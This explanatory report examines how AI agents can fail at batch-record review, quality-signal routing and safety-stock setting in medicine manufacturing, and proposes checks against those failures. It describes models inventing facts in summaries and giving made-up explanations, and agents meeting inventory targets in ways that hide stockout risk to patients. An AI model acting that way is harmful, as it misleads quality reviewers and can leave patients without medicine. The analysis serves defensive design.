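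The biggest change concerns safety stock. The tablet plant from earlier sells 100,000 packs a month. Suppose it keeps 100,000 packs of safety stock, and an agent cuts that to 25,000 because the past year was calm. Then the quality unit holds a batch for three weeks, during which patients need about 70,000 packs. The old safety stock would have covered them, but the reduced stock is 45,000 packs short, or almost two weeks of sales.

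If pharmacies can supply an equivalent tablet, the company loses sales and perhaps some customers. If the company's tablet is the only treatment for a serious disease and each pack lasts a month, 45,000 patients can't refill their prescription on time. That may well be worse than wrongly releasing a batch with a minor fault. For such a medicine, cutting safety stock ranks at the top with quality signals and release, and rejecting a good batch also moves up. This concern is realistic, since the European Medicines Agency describes quality and manufacturing problems as a significant cause of shortages.

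The ranking would differ in other industries. A car plant can stop for lack of a single cheap part, so too little stock may cost more than a slightly scratched batch of trim. Raising stock by mistake is worse for fresh food than for tablets, because the surplus spoils within days. A faulty aircraft bracket may stay in service for decades, so a wrong "use as is" decision would rank near the top. A company should therefore fill in the table for each product, or at least for each group of similar products, before it decides what an agent may do.

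In medicines, the risk of a decision often depends more on its direction than on its type. Holding a batch, raising stock or escalating a case is usually safer than releasing the batch, cutting stock or closing the case. An agent's safer choices still need limits. The European Medicines Agency notes that measures to reduce one risk can introduce new ones or make existing ones worse. An agent that holds every slightly unusual batch lengthens the lead time and depletes the safety stock, and one that escalates every complaint can make the serious ones hard to find in the quality team's queue.

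## How can an agent go wrong when it judges a batch or routes a quality problem?

Reviewing a batch record means reading it, comparing it with the right limits, looking up anything else that happened to the batch, judging whether the explanations hold, and writing a summary for whoever decides. An agent can fail at any of these steps, and an early failure is hard to spot because all the later work can look correct. Routing a quality signal is harder in one respect, because the agent usually has to classify the signal and choose a handler before anyone knows how serious the problem is.

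PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) advises inspectors that simple, consistent tasks with a well-defined result generally carry less risk of data failure than open-ended tasks with subjective outcomes. The guide isn't about AI agents, but the distinction applies to their work too. Checking a yield against its limits is simple and well defined, whereas deciding whether ten minutes of overweight tablets matters is open-ended.

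### From the first page to the summary

The first risk is missing data. An agent needs a digital version of any paper record, and the conversion loses information. The workflow that Agarwal and colleagues tested on three batch records read handwriting with about 85 percent accuracy and captured production steps with 75 to 83 percent accuracy. Errors came from inspectors' notes written across printed fields, abbreviations that only one site used, and tables that ran over several pages, so that values landed in the wrong column. Misread handwriting matters because deviations often first appear in the handwritten additions, while the printed text is much the same for every batch.

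An empty field is also ambiguous. The operator may have skipped the weight check, the scanner may have cut off the edge of the page, or the software may have failed to read the entry. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this problem from using language models to extract facts from US vehicle recall notices. One notice named the lorry brands Peterbilt and Kenworth but referred readers to another document for the list of models, and a language model left the "vehicle models" field blank. Three reviewers rated the blank as incorrect and a fourth rated it as mostly correct. In a batch record, an agent needs separate entries for "not done", "not readable" and "not applicable". Otherwise the summary that reaches the reviewer can report a missing weight check as "no issues found".

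The next risk is the wrong version of a specification. Suppose the plant tightened its limit for tablet weight from five to four percent off target in March. The agent searches the document store and retrieves the old specification, which matches the search words just as well. A sample that is 4.5 percent too heavy then passes. Nothing in the agent's output looks odd, since the weight is right, the comparison is right and the document is real. Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026), in *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, recommend version control for any documents that a language model searches, and a separate check on critical details in its output, such as batch numbers and drug names. The version number of the specification belongs in that check. It would be safer still not to let the agent search for the limits at all, and to have the quality system supply the version that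 applies to the batch. (An agent can also write a bad specification itself, which was part of the FDA's complaint in the Purolea warning letter.)

An agent can miss a deviation that was recorded but not linked to the batch. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for how people and agents hand work to each other, gives the example of a sterile filling line. At 03:14 the air pressure in a sealed enclosure drops to 8.2 millibar, below the minimum of 10, and stays low for six minutes. The pressure trace is in the historian, the deviation is in the quality management system, and the shift leader's note is on the daily management board. The batch record is split between the planning system and a paper file. An agent that reads only the batch record would find nothing wrong. Even with access to all these records, it could miss the connection if someone mistyped the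 batch number or filed the deviation under the machine rather than the batch.

An agent can also miss links within one document. Because the workflow from Agarwal and colleagues reads a record in chunks, it may not connect a deviation described over several pages to the corrective action. The risk is greatest in records of more than 150 pages. The workflow also failed to connect vague references, such as "as per above procedure", to what they referred to.

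An invented justification is more dangerous than a gap because it looks like an answer. *Can Foundational Large Language Models Assist with Conducting Pharmaceuticals Manufacturing Investigations?* (Salami, Smith-Goettler and Yadav, 2024) tested three language models on 20 real investigation reports from the drug maker Merck & Co. The models had to extract the date, the manufacturing site, the affected batches, the effect on quality and the root cause. All three got every date right, but one report did not name the site, and Claude-2 supplied one anyway. The report concerned one company's product and mentioned a contract manufacturer in a state where that company also had its own plant, so the model named that plant. When the researchers asked for its reasoning, the model gave this same plausible but mistaken explanation.

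The models in that test (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-2) are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the kind of error still matters. Because operators normally set aside overweight tablets, an agent might write that they did so when the record of the drifting press contains no such entry. Asking the agent to explain its answer is a weak check because, as Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, a model's explanation is more output and need not describe how it reached the answer. A better check is to require a passage from the record for every statement and have separate software confirm that the passage exists. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the statement.

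Megahed and colleagues give a good rule for handling missing information. If a maintenance report describes an overheated motor but gives no cause, the model should report the cause as unknown.

Finally, the agent may read everything correctly and leave the decisive line out of its summary. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the summary contains nothing to check against the record. In the three records that Agarwal and colleagues converted, the output contained only 54 to 71 percent of the original words, although their measure of preserved meaning stayed above 93 percent. They take this as a sign that the workflow keeps the meaning and drops the clutter. That may be mostly true, but an average can't show whether the missing words included "tablets not segregated". One defence is a fixed list of questions that the agent must answer for every batch, even if the answer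 is "none found". The list should favour the data that matter most. For a tablet, PIC/S gives more weight to the test for the amount of active ingredient than to the test for how easily the tablet crumbles.

### Finding the cause of a deviation

The reviewer also has to judge whether the investigation found the real cause. Drapeau warns that an agent's ability to retrieve and summarise old deviation reports is not evidence that it can determine a root cause.

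An agent can settle on the first explanation that fits. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, describes this tendency. At the tablet plant, a worn part would explain the overweight tablets, but so would a new lot of ingredient that flows differently through the press. If the agent stops at the worn part, mechanics will replace it and the plant will keep using the new lot, even if that lot is the cause.

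To address this, the vehicle project gives the same incident to several agents that work separately with different methods. One method is to ask "why?" repeatedly to trace an effect to its source. Another is to compare where and when the fault occurred with where and when it could have occurred but didn't. When agents with different methods arrive at the same mechanism, the system ranks that explanation higher. The design is sensible, but agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigators. Bechmann and Albrechtsen caution that two language models can have overlapping weaknesses, so they would use a second model only to supplement other checks.

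Using more agents does not necessarily give better answers. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a coordinated group of agents on two real failures from nightly tests at Westermo, a maker of industrial network equipment. Six practitioners judged the reports and found neither arrangement consistently better. Over 120 runs, the single agent was faster and cheaper. Two failures are too few to settle the question, but the result gives a factory little reason to start with the more complicated system.

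How the agent reached its answer also matters. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of faults in cloud computing, scores whether a model named the right location and type of fault. It separately checks the model's reasoning for flaws such as unsupported causal links, events in the wrong order and fixation on an early idea. Some of these flaws are easy to check for in a factory. For example, an agent has the order of events wrong if it blames overweight tablets at 10:10 on a part that broke at 10:40.

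Most of this evidence comes from software, where engineers can often reproduce a fault at will. Studies of factory faults tend to be small. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) evaluates its method on three fault scenarios from a production line for car pressure sensors. In the Merck test, models several times named one of the major contributing factors as the main root cause. Salami and colleagues counted these answers as acceptable and expected better prompts to fix most of them. That is fair for data extraction, but a plant that corrects only a contributing factor may see the deviation again.

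An agent can also repeat mistakes from past records. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025), based on interviews with experts, describes rushed closures and the "human error" cliché in drug makers' investigations. An agent that looks for similar old cases will repeatedly find that cliché. The article instead proposes using language models as devil's advocates that challenge the investigator's explanation. This seems a better first use than writing the conclusion, because a wrong conclusion may close the case, whereas a wrong challenge takes up a few minutes of the investigator's time.

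### Two older kinds of automation

Drug makers automated parts of batch review well before language models. In review by exception, an electronic system collects data from the equipment and the tests during production, and reports only exceptions and deviations. Staff normally don't review the rest. According to Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz, in *Case Study 7 Manufacturing Execution Systems Electronic Batch Records*, this is acceptable if the plant has fully validated the process, the equipment and the systems, which means that it has documented evidence that they work as intended. SG Systems Global, a software vendor, lists typical exceptions: missing entries, attempts to use the wrong lot, results out of tolerance, overrides and recorded deviations. The vendor is blunt about the precondition: "If upstream controls are weak, RBE becomes theater." (RBE is short for review by exception.)

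Real-time release testing replaces some or all of the laboratory tests on the finished product with measurements during production. For example, an instrument might shine near-infrared light on tablets as they leave the press and calculate how much active ingredient they contain. The control system then compares the result with limits the regulator has approved. The plant no longer waits for the laboratory, but the quality unit still has to review the batch record and decide whether to release the batch.

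Both methods are easier to check than an agent because their criteria are fixed in advance. If a weight more than five percent off target counts as an exception, a tester can enter weights 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 percent off target, leave the field empty, and scan the wrong drum. The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, which covers computer systems in medicines manufacturing, calls for such boundary tests. It would also require alarm limits to stay within validated specifications and allow only authorised users to change them. The near-infrared calculation may rest on a statistical model, but it estimates one quantity, which the laboratory can measure in the same tablets. When a fixed check fails, engineers can usually trace the error to a sensor, a limit or a rule.

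An agent that looks for "anything important" in a record has no list of right answers, but it may find things that no rule covers. If twenty samples in a row rise gradually from zero to 4.8 percent overweight, a rule with a five percent limit flags none of them, while an agent might notice the drift. A plant can use both by having fixed rules produce the list of exceptions and letting the agent add to it but not remove anything.

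### Why 98 percent accuracy can be worthless

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 batches, of which 20 should be rejected. An agent catches 95 percent of the bad batches and passes 98 percent of the good ones. It stops 19 bad batches and misses one, and it wrongly stops about 20 of the 980 good batches. It gets about 979 decisions right, an accuracy of 97.9 percent.

A rule that releases every batch gets 980 of 1,000 decisions right, or 98 percent. That is slightly higher than the agent's score, even though the rule releases all 20 bad batches.

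Accuracy is a misleading measure here because bad batches are rare and it counts every error equally. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one makes the most important error ten times as often as the other, as the middle row of the table shows.

| Policy | Bad batches released | Good batches stopped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that catches 95% of bad batches | 1 | About 20 | 97.9% |
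| Agent that catches 50% of bad batches | 10 | 11 | 97.9% |
| Release everything | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |

A buyer should therefore ask for two separate figures: the share of bad batches that the agent catches and the share of good batches that it passes. The first is reliable only if the test includes enough bad batches. It also helps to know what share of the agent's holds are justified, which depends on how common bad batches are. In the example, about half are justified, since 19 of roughly 39 stopped batches are bad. At a better plant with only two bad batches in 1,000, the same agent would be just as accurate but would still stop about 20 good batches, so fewer than one hold in ten would be justified.

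Comparing an agent with human reviewers is difficult. Bechmann and Albrechtsen want an automated system to miss no more quality problems than the process it replaces, and the draft PIC/S annex rules out any increase in overall risk. But according to Drapeau, most organisations have never measured their reviewers' error rate. Past release decisions don't show it. If a reviewer wrongly released a batch and nobody complained, the records list that batch as good, and a test based on those records would count an agent's correct decision to stop it as an error.

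Overall figures can hide weak spots in simpler tasks too. In the recall test by Megahed and colleagues, two small language models extracted the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years from 30 notices. Four reviewers gave 720 ratings, of which 98.6 percent were "correct". All four rated the same outputs, so the ratings cover only 180 extracted facts. The manufacturer was right every time, while vehicle models scored 97.1 percent. These are good results for cheap language models, but a batch record has far more than three fields. At the overall error rate of 1.4 percent, a record with 300 entries would contain about four errors.

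The results were worse when a model had to choose a category. In a second test, 21 researchers checked facts that a model had extracted from 45 of their own papers. They rated every summary as correct or mostly correct, but for the 14 papers on reliability engineering, only 42.9 percent of the ratings for "data type" were that good. Some of those papers didn't fit any of the categories, so a stronger model alone would not have solved the problem. Megahed and colleagues rewrote the definitions, added "not applicable", and had a second model classify each paper independently. When the two classifications differ, a larger model makes the final choice. In a check of 125 papers, the first two models agreed on 82 percent of the single-choice classifications. A plant could also have two models classify each deviation and send disagreements to a person.

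No published study appears to measure how many bad batches a language-model agent misses in a realistic set of complete batch records. Enveda's test, described earlier, counted issues in one set of records and did not cover release decisions. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that peer-reviewed validation studies are scarce for pharmaceutical quality work in general. Few companies may have the data to publish. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson, 2026) reports an audience poll in which only 16 percent said their organisation was using AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review.

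### When should an agent escalate?

Routing a complaint or deviation also involves two kinds of error with very different costs. Call the cost of a false alarm C_false and the cost of a missed serious problem C_miss, and let p be the probability that the problem is serious. Escalating is a mistake only if the problem turns out to be harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving the signal alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

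p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalation is a probability of 1/201, or about 0.5 percent. The agent should therefore escalate a complaint with a one percent chance of being serious, even though 99 out of 100 such complaints will prove harmless. This feels wrong to most people, and an agent that picks the most likely class will get it wrong too, because it will classify the complaint as "minor".

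The probability threshold for escalation depends on what the escalation involves. Asking a colleague to look at a photo takes little effort, so even a tiny probability of a problem justifies it. Stopping a production line is much more disruptive, so it should require a correspondingly higher probability. A plant needs a separate threshold for each action, and somebody in the quality unit has to decide how much weight to give each consequence, because an agent can't work out how much a missed contamination should count.

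The formula also needs a trustworthy probability. Among signals that the agent scores at one percent, about one in a hundred should turn out to be serious. A classifier can meet this standard if its developers check its scores against enough past cases. A trustworthy probability is harder to get from a language model because, as Drapeau notes, the probability a model assigns to its next words does not measure whether the statement is true. With a threshold of 0.5 percent, the decision depends on telling 0.3 percent from 0.8 percent, which is hard for anybody.

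There is little direct evidence on how language models route factory complaints, so the nearest comparison is medical triage, where the task is to decide how urgently a patient needs care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, with 150 responses from each. The chatbots rated the urgency too low in 5 to 13 percent of all responses and in 8 to 22 percent of the high-risk cases. Part of that difference arises because a case that belongs in the lowest class cannot be underrated. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated seven cases and overrated eight, while Grok 4.1 underrated 20 and overrated 11. If a miss costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, a well-tuned system should produce far more false alarms than misses. A manufacturer that asks a general-purpose model "how serious is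 this?" should not assume that the answer reflects what misses and false alarms cost the company.

An agent that routes a quality problem must choose the right person as well as the right class. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes a rule in pharmaceutical quality work that whoever investigates a deviation may not approve the corrective action that follows. An agent that sends every difficult task to the most experienced engineer would break this rule. A guardrail can catch the mistake by comparing the investigator's name with the approver's.

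### What extra alarms do to the queue

The threshold formula assumes that a false alarm costs the same however many there are. In practice, each one also delays the cases behind it. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order, while cases arrive at random and vary in how long they take. The average wait before the reviewer starts on a case is

average wait = load / (1 − load) × average handling time

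where load is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. At 80 percent load, a case waits four handling times (0.8/0.2). At 95 percent it waits 19 (0.95/0.05). At 100 percent the queue keeps growing.

Suppose a reviewer can handle 100 cases in a month of 20 working days, or five a day. With 80 cases a month, the average wait is 0.8 days. The plant then lowers the agent's threshold for escalation, which adds 15 cases, nearly all harmless. The average wait rises to 3.8 days, for serious cases as well as harmless ones. In a real team that shares the work, waits would start to climb at a higher load, but they would still rise steeply as the team approached full capacity.

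The low threshold may still be right, but the plant may need another reviewer, or it can use the agent to make each case quicker to handle. If the agent gathers the earlier cases and test results beforehand and saves the reviewer a fifth of the time, the same 95 cases take up 76 percent of the month. The average wait then falls to about half a day, which is shorter than before the plant lowered the threshold. An agent that only supplies information may therefore help more with a serious complaint than one that decides where to send it.

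Sorting the queue by severity also helps. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* tests this on hospital incident reports. A language model trained to rank reports did better than both a version trained to classify them and the severity ratings from the staff who filed them. The first 20 reports were all severe with either model, but among the first 200, the ranking model found about 20 percent more of the severe events than the classifier. A serious case that the model ranks near the bottom could still wait indefinitely. A maximum waiting time for every case limits this risk.

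### Missed deadlines and hidden trends

Some signals have a legal deadline. In the United States, the company that holds a drug's approval must alert the FDA within three working days of receiving information that a distributed batch has failed its specification or deteriorated significantly. In the example with 95 cases a month, the average case would wait past that deadline before anybody opened it, even if the agent had classified it correctly.

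A wrong classification makes the delay much longer. Suppose a pharmacist reports that the tablets in one bottle are crumbling. The agent classifies the complaint as cosmetic and adds it to a list that staff read once a month. Three weeks later someone reads it and sends tablets to the laboratory, where they fail testing. The company can hardly argue that the three days began with the test result, because it already had the pharmacist's report. Raising the classification now gets the problem to the right person but can't recover the lost time.

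Manufacturers shouldn't wait for proof under the European rules for medical devices either. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* explains that they must report a serious incident once they establish or reasonably suspect a causal link. Its example is an AI system that sorts prostate scans. If several patients whose scans it sorted later turn out to have significant cancer, the hospital should report the cluster as a suspected serious incident. An agent that routes complaints should therefore be able to mark a case as "possibly reportable" regardless of how strong the evidence is.

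An agent that handles one signal at a time can easily miss a cluster. Suppose a press has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious fault, and a complaint about crumbling, dust or broken tablets is three times as likely if the fault exists. One complaint raises the probability to about 0.3 percent, which is below the threshold of 0.5 percent. Three complaints about the same press raise it to about 2.6 percent, if they are otherwise independent. An agent that files the three separately under "packaging", "appearance" and "transport damage" will close them all, because each closure looks reasonable on its own.

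People make the same mistake. In the presentation *Applying AI/ML to Deviation Trend Analysis*, Coyne (2026) describes how the drug maker Eli Lilly used to look for trends within categories that the writers of deviation reports had chosen, and missed themes that ran across them. Lilly's new tool turns the text of each report into numbers that represent its meaning, groups reports with similar numbers, and has a language model name each group. Quality staff decide whether a group is a real trend. Coyne gives no figures for how many trends the tool finds or misses.

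The Merck test showed that similar wording is an imperfect guide to whether deviations are related. Salami and colleagues used the same kind of numbers to compare the 20 deviations, and the highest-scoring pairs they checked were related, such as two reports about broken glass. But many unrelated pairs also scored around 0.9 out of 1, because all the reports concerned the same kind of work. HKU SPACE's *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process* describes a later design in which the company added filters for deviation type, product line and root cause. (MSD is Merck's name outside the US and Canada.) Filters make the search more precise, but it can again miss related deviations if someone entered the wrong type.

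Clear criteria for what counts as a recurrence may help as much as better software. *A systematic approach to classify and reduce recurrent deviations* reports that recurring deviations fell by 78 percent after a drug company defined such criteria, changed how it investigated deviations and redesigned its deviation system. The company made these changes together, so the effect of each is unknown.

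An agent that judges a whole month of complaints at once may get more individual complaints wrong, even if its overall score improves. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested language models that decided which research papers belonged in a review, either one by one or several at a time. In one review, judging papers together raised the overall score from 0.37 to 0.46, but 85 individual decisions got worse and only 29 got better. For complaints, a worse decision could be a missed contamination. A plant can avoid much of this risk by having the agent classify each complaint alone and then look for groups in a second pass, which may raise a complaint's class but never lower it.

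## How does an agent set safety stock, and how does it get it wrong?

Safety stock has a textbook formula, so an agent that sets it has less to judge than one that reads a batch record. Most of the danger lies in the numbers that go into the formula, because a wrong one still gives a precise-looking answer. The standard version is:

safety stock = z × √(L·σ_D² + D²·σ_L²)

Suppose the tablet plant also makes a niche medicine that sells about 100 packs a day.

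| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Average demand per day | 100 packs |
| σ_D | Standard deviation of daily demand, a measure of how widely days differ from the average | 20 packs |
| L | Average lead time | 90 days |
| σ_L | Standard deviation of the lead time | 15 days |
| z | How many standard deviations of cover the company wants | 1.645 |

The part under the root adds two kinds of uncertainty. Daily swings in demand partly cancel out over 90 days and contribute 90 × 20², or 36,000. Each extra day of waiting uses up about 100 packs, so uncertain delivery contributes 100² × 15², or 2,250,000. The square root of the total is about 1,512 packs, the standard deviation of demand during the lead time.

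The value of z comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, where 95 percent of outcomes lie below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations. Multiplying 1,512 by 1.645 gives a safety stock of about 2,490 packs. With that much, the plant has a 95 percent chance of getting through a cycle, the time from one delivery to the next, without running out. If the supplier always delivered on time, about 310 packs would be enough.

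### One wrong number

Suppose an agent takes the standard deviation of the lead time to be 5 days instead of 15. The formula then gives a safety stock of about 880 packs, and the true chance of getting through a cycle without a stockout falls to about 72 percent. With four cycles a year, the chance of at least one stockout rises from about 19 percent to 73 percent.

An agent can arrive at 5 days without making an obvious mistake. It might use the carrier's transit times, which leave out the wait for testing and release. It might count only completed deliveries and so ignore the latest order, which is still open and already a month overdue. Or it might have too little history. If the true figure is 15 days, an estimate from six past deliveries will be below about 7 days one time in twenty, and a plant that orders once a quarter needs a year and a half to collect six deliveries.

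The smaller stock covers a delivery delay of almost nine days. Until a longer delay occurs, the change looks like a saving, because the plant holds 1,600 fewer packs and no customer has complained. When a delivery comes 20 days late, the plant has nothing to sell for about 11 days, and replacement stock is then about 90 days away.

### When the formula doesn't fit

The formula assumes that demand and lead time vary independently, that one day's demand is unrelated to the next day's, and that total demand during the lead time is roughly normally distributed. These assumptions often fail. According to *The effect of lead-time variability* (1986), the normal approximation will often cause significant errors because the true distribution usually has a long tail of high values. *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand* gives examples in which the standard procedure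 produces results far from those intended.

Quality holds can produce such a tail. Suppose nine deliveries in ten take 85 days, and the tenth takes 135 because the quality unit investigates the batch. The average is still 90 days and the standard deviation 15, so the formula still gives 2,490 packs of safety stock. But each held batch leaves the plant about 2,000 packs short, or 20 days of sales, and the chance of getting through a cycle without running out is 90 percent. Raising it to 95 percent would take about 4,500 packs. The average and standard deviation don't show this pattern, so an agent should also look at the individual deliveries.

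Demand and supply may not be independent, because one event can affect both. If two drug makers buy an ingredient from the same supplier and the supplier has trouble, customers of the first maker to run out turn to the other, whose own delivery is also late. Forecast errors can also be correlated over time. *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance* explains that ignoring these links makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is and leads to the wrong safety stock.

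### Sales records, units and targets

Sales records don't show what customers wanted to buy on days when the shelf was empty. *Towards Optimal Inventory Control under Censored Demand* (Han, Fan et al., 2026) notes that a stockout reveals only that demand exceeded the stock. Suppose the plant sells 2,000 packs in 20 days and has none to sell for the next ten. An agent that divides 2,000 by 30 concludes that demand has dropped to 67 packs a day. It then plans for about 6,000 packs of demand during the lead time instead of 9,000, and calculates a smaller safety stock. With those settings, the plant would avoid a stockout in only about one cycle in five, and each new stockout would make demand look even lower.

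The simplest correction is to leave out the days without stock, which brings the estimate back to 100, but this doesn't help when stock ran out partway through most days. One of Han and colleagues' methods is designed to favour higher estimates, so that the company keeps enough stock to learn what customers would buy. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) points out that many retailers don't experiment with stock levels in this way. They set a policy from old sales data and keep it, so they don't discover the demand that past stockouts hid.

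An agent can also make the opposite mistake and order too much because it adds lost sales to the backlog. The plant still owes packs to customers who wait for the next delivery, but not to those who buy elsewhere. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) lists this confusion, along with misread lead times, among the small errors that turn into recurring costs.

Mixed units cause similar trouble. If the planning system stores the lead-time deviation in weeks, 15 days appears as 2.1. An agent that enters 2.1 next to daily demand gets a safety stock of about 470 packs instead of 2,490, and both figures look equally plausible. Online explanations of the formula can also mislead an agent. SCMDOJO, a supply chain website, labels σ_L as the deviation of demand during the lead time. Using that number would give more than 31,000 packs, which a planner would probably notice. Factory Physics'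 *Inventory Part II Calculating Safety Stock Correctly* criticises another published version that leaves out the variation in demand. For the niche medicine, that version is only about 20 packs off, because late deliveries account for nearly all the uncertainty. If the lead time varied by just one day, it would give less than half the stock needed, so a test on one product could miss the mistake.

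A single late delivery can also change the safety stock a lot. Suppose ten deliveries averaged 90 days with a standard deviation of 5, and then a canal closure delays the eleventh until day 150. The calculated deviation jumps to almost 19 days and the safety stock from 880 to about 3,090 packs. Whether that increase is excessive depends on how likely another closure is, and eleven deliveries are too few to estimate that. A cap on each change would limit the increase but wouldn't help determine whether the extra stock is needed.

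A target can also lead an agent to set safety stock too low, even when the agent does exactly what it was asked. *The Effect of Lead Time Uncertainty on Safety Stocks* (Chopra, Reinhardt and Dada, 2004) describes growing pressure on companies to hold less inventory without hurting service. If a manager tells an agent to free up working capital, the money tied up in stock and other daily needs, the agent might cut the safety stock by a third, to 1,660 packs. This raises the risk of running out in a given cycle from 5 percent to almost 14 percent. The saving appears in the next monthly report, but no report shows the added risk until the packs run out.

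A target of "95 percent service" can mean that 95 percent of order cycles pass without a stockout, or that the plant fills 95 percent of demand from stock. If the plant orders 9,000 packs at a time, filling 95 percent of demand takes only about 340 packs of safety stock, but the plant would run out in about four cycles out of ten. According to lecture slides from UT Dallas, larger orders raise the share of demand filled without changing the chance of a stockout in each cycle. An agent could therefore meet the demand target by ordering in larger lots while patients face the same risk of a stockout.

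### How language models order when left to themselves

A language model can also choose a stock level without using a formula. Researchers often test this with the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once, before knowing demand, and can't keep what is left over. The best order is larger when each sale earns more. People tend to order too little of high-margin goods and too much of low-margin ones. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. GPT-4 strayed up to 70 percent further from the best order than people did, while GPT-4o came close to it. The models also moved their orders toward the latest demand figure more than people do, and the biases remained even when the prompt included the correct formula. *AIM-Bench* (2025) found similar anchoring on past demand across several inventory tasks.

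Those models are old, but newer ones also have trouble with ordering. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models run a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks, with hidden problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers. Each model named 84 to 88 percent of the problems, usually within a week, but their costs differed far more. On a scale where 0 is a simple ordering rule that ignores every warning sign and 1 is a statistical method with the same information as the models, GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored below zero, which means they cost more overall than the simple rule.

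The agents ordered both too much and too little. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro flew in extra units, locked in freight rates for four weeks and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and weekly demand was about 20. It still had storage and freight bills to pay after the closure ended. In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port but counted the 104 units stuck behind it as stock it could rely on. It ordered nothing more and finished with four weeks out of stock.

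Shortage warnings are a particular concern for medicines. In *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), language models played the FDA, competing drug makers and a group of healthcare providers that buys one medicine. The simulated FDA issued alerts only after a shortage was confirmed in one version, and warned of possible shortages early in the other. The early alerts raised average stockpiling from 7.7 to 16.9 percent, but total supply barely changed because the drug makers were too unsure of future demand to expand.

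The buyer's response made sense for the buyer, since holding extra packs cost less than running out, but it didn't increase the total supply of medicine. The size of the effect is uncertain because Cui and colleagues measured it on a group of past shortages that ended about 35 percent sooner in their simulation than in reality. The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) found that three of four recent models overreacted to storm warnings.

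### Should the agent choose the number or feed an optimiser?

Alternatively, the agent can gather the inputs while conventional software, an optimiser, calculates the order. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs on 1,320 simulated inventory problems, some of them based on real fashion sales. It also tested an agent that sees the optimiser's recommendation and can override it. The table shows the scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, where 1 means serving every customer with no stock left over.

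| Who sets the order | All problems | Delivery always takes four weeks | Delivery times vary and some orders never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser alone | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Agent alone | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Agent supplies inputs, optimiser decides | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Optimiser recommends, agent decides | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

With a long but reliable lead time, the agent did worst when it chose orders alone and best when it supplied inputs to the optimiser. It detected shifts in demand but had trouble tracking orders in transit. It also responded weakly to costs. When the cost of a lost sale rose from one to 19 times the cost of a week's storage, the share of weeks in which the agent had stock left over rose only from 74 to 76 percent, while the optimiser's share rose from 47 to 60 percent.

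The last column supports letting the agent decide. The optimiser assumed that every order would arrive, whereas the agent could work out that one was lost and order again. Real supply chains produce many events that a formula doesn't account for, such as a fire at a supplier's plant.

However, a better optimiser can close much of that gap. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the online retailer JD.com, used a language model only at the design stage, for example to estimate from product descriptions when winter coats sell. Conventional software then placed every order. The system scored 0.63 on the same problems, and about 0.49 where some orders never arrived. Without the language model's contributions, it still scored 0.62. These results probably overstate the system's performance, since its developers made some design choices after seeing test results. The benchmark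 also reveals true demand during stockouts, which a factory's sales records don't show.

Duan and colleagues argue more strongly for using an optimiser. Their agent interviewed a simulated manager, filled in a table of inputs and passed it to conventional optimisation software. This cut costs by 32.1 percent compared with letting GPT-4o decide. Giving GPT-4o the exact inputs didn't help it, so they concluded that its weakness was calculation. The best models no longer have this weakness. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a description of each type of inventory problem and a tool for running code. The ordering methods it wrote matched or beat the best published ones on almost every test.

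A strong model can therefore write a good optimiser, but in Baek's tests every input was exactly right. If the lead-time deviation is entered as 5 days when it should be 15, any optimiser will use the wrong figure. Letting an agent rewrite the calculation for each decision adds another risk. *ORLoopBench* shows that a rewritten optimisation program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. A plant is better off testing one version and keeping it fixed.

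For most products with long lead times, the agent should supply the inputs and flag unusual events, while the optimiser sets the safety-stock level and a planner approves it. Baek and colleagues found some support for keeping the planner. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who saw both the optimiser's and the agent's recommendations before deciding scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the agent deciding without human input. People who only gave the agent occasional guidance scored 0.46.

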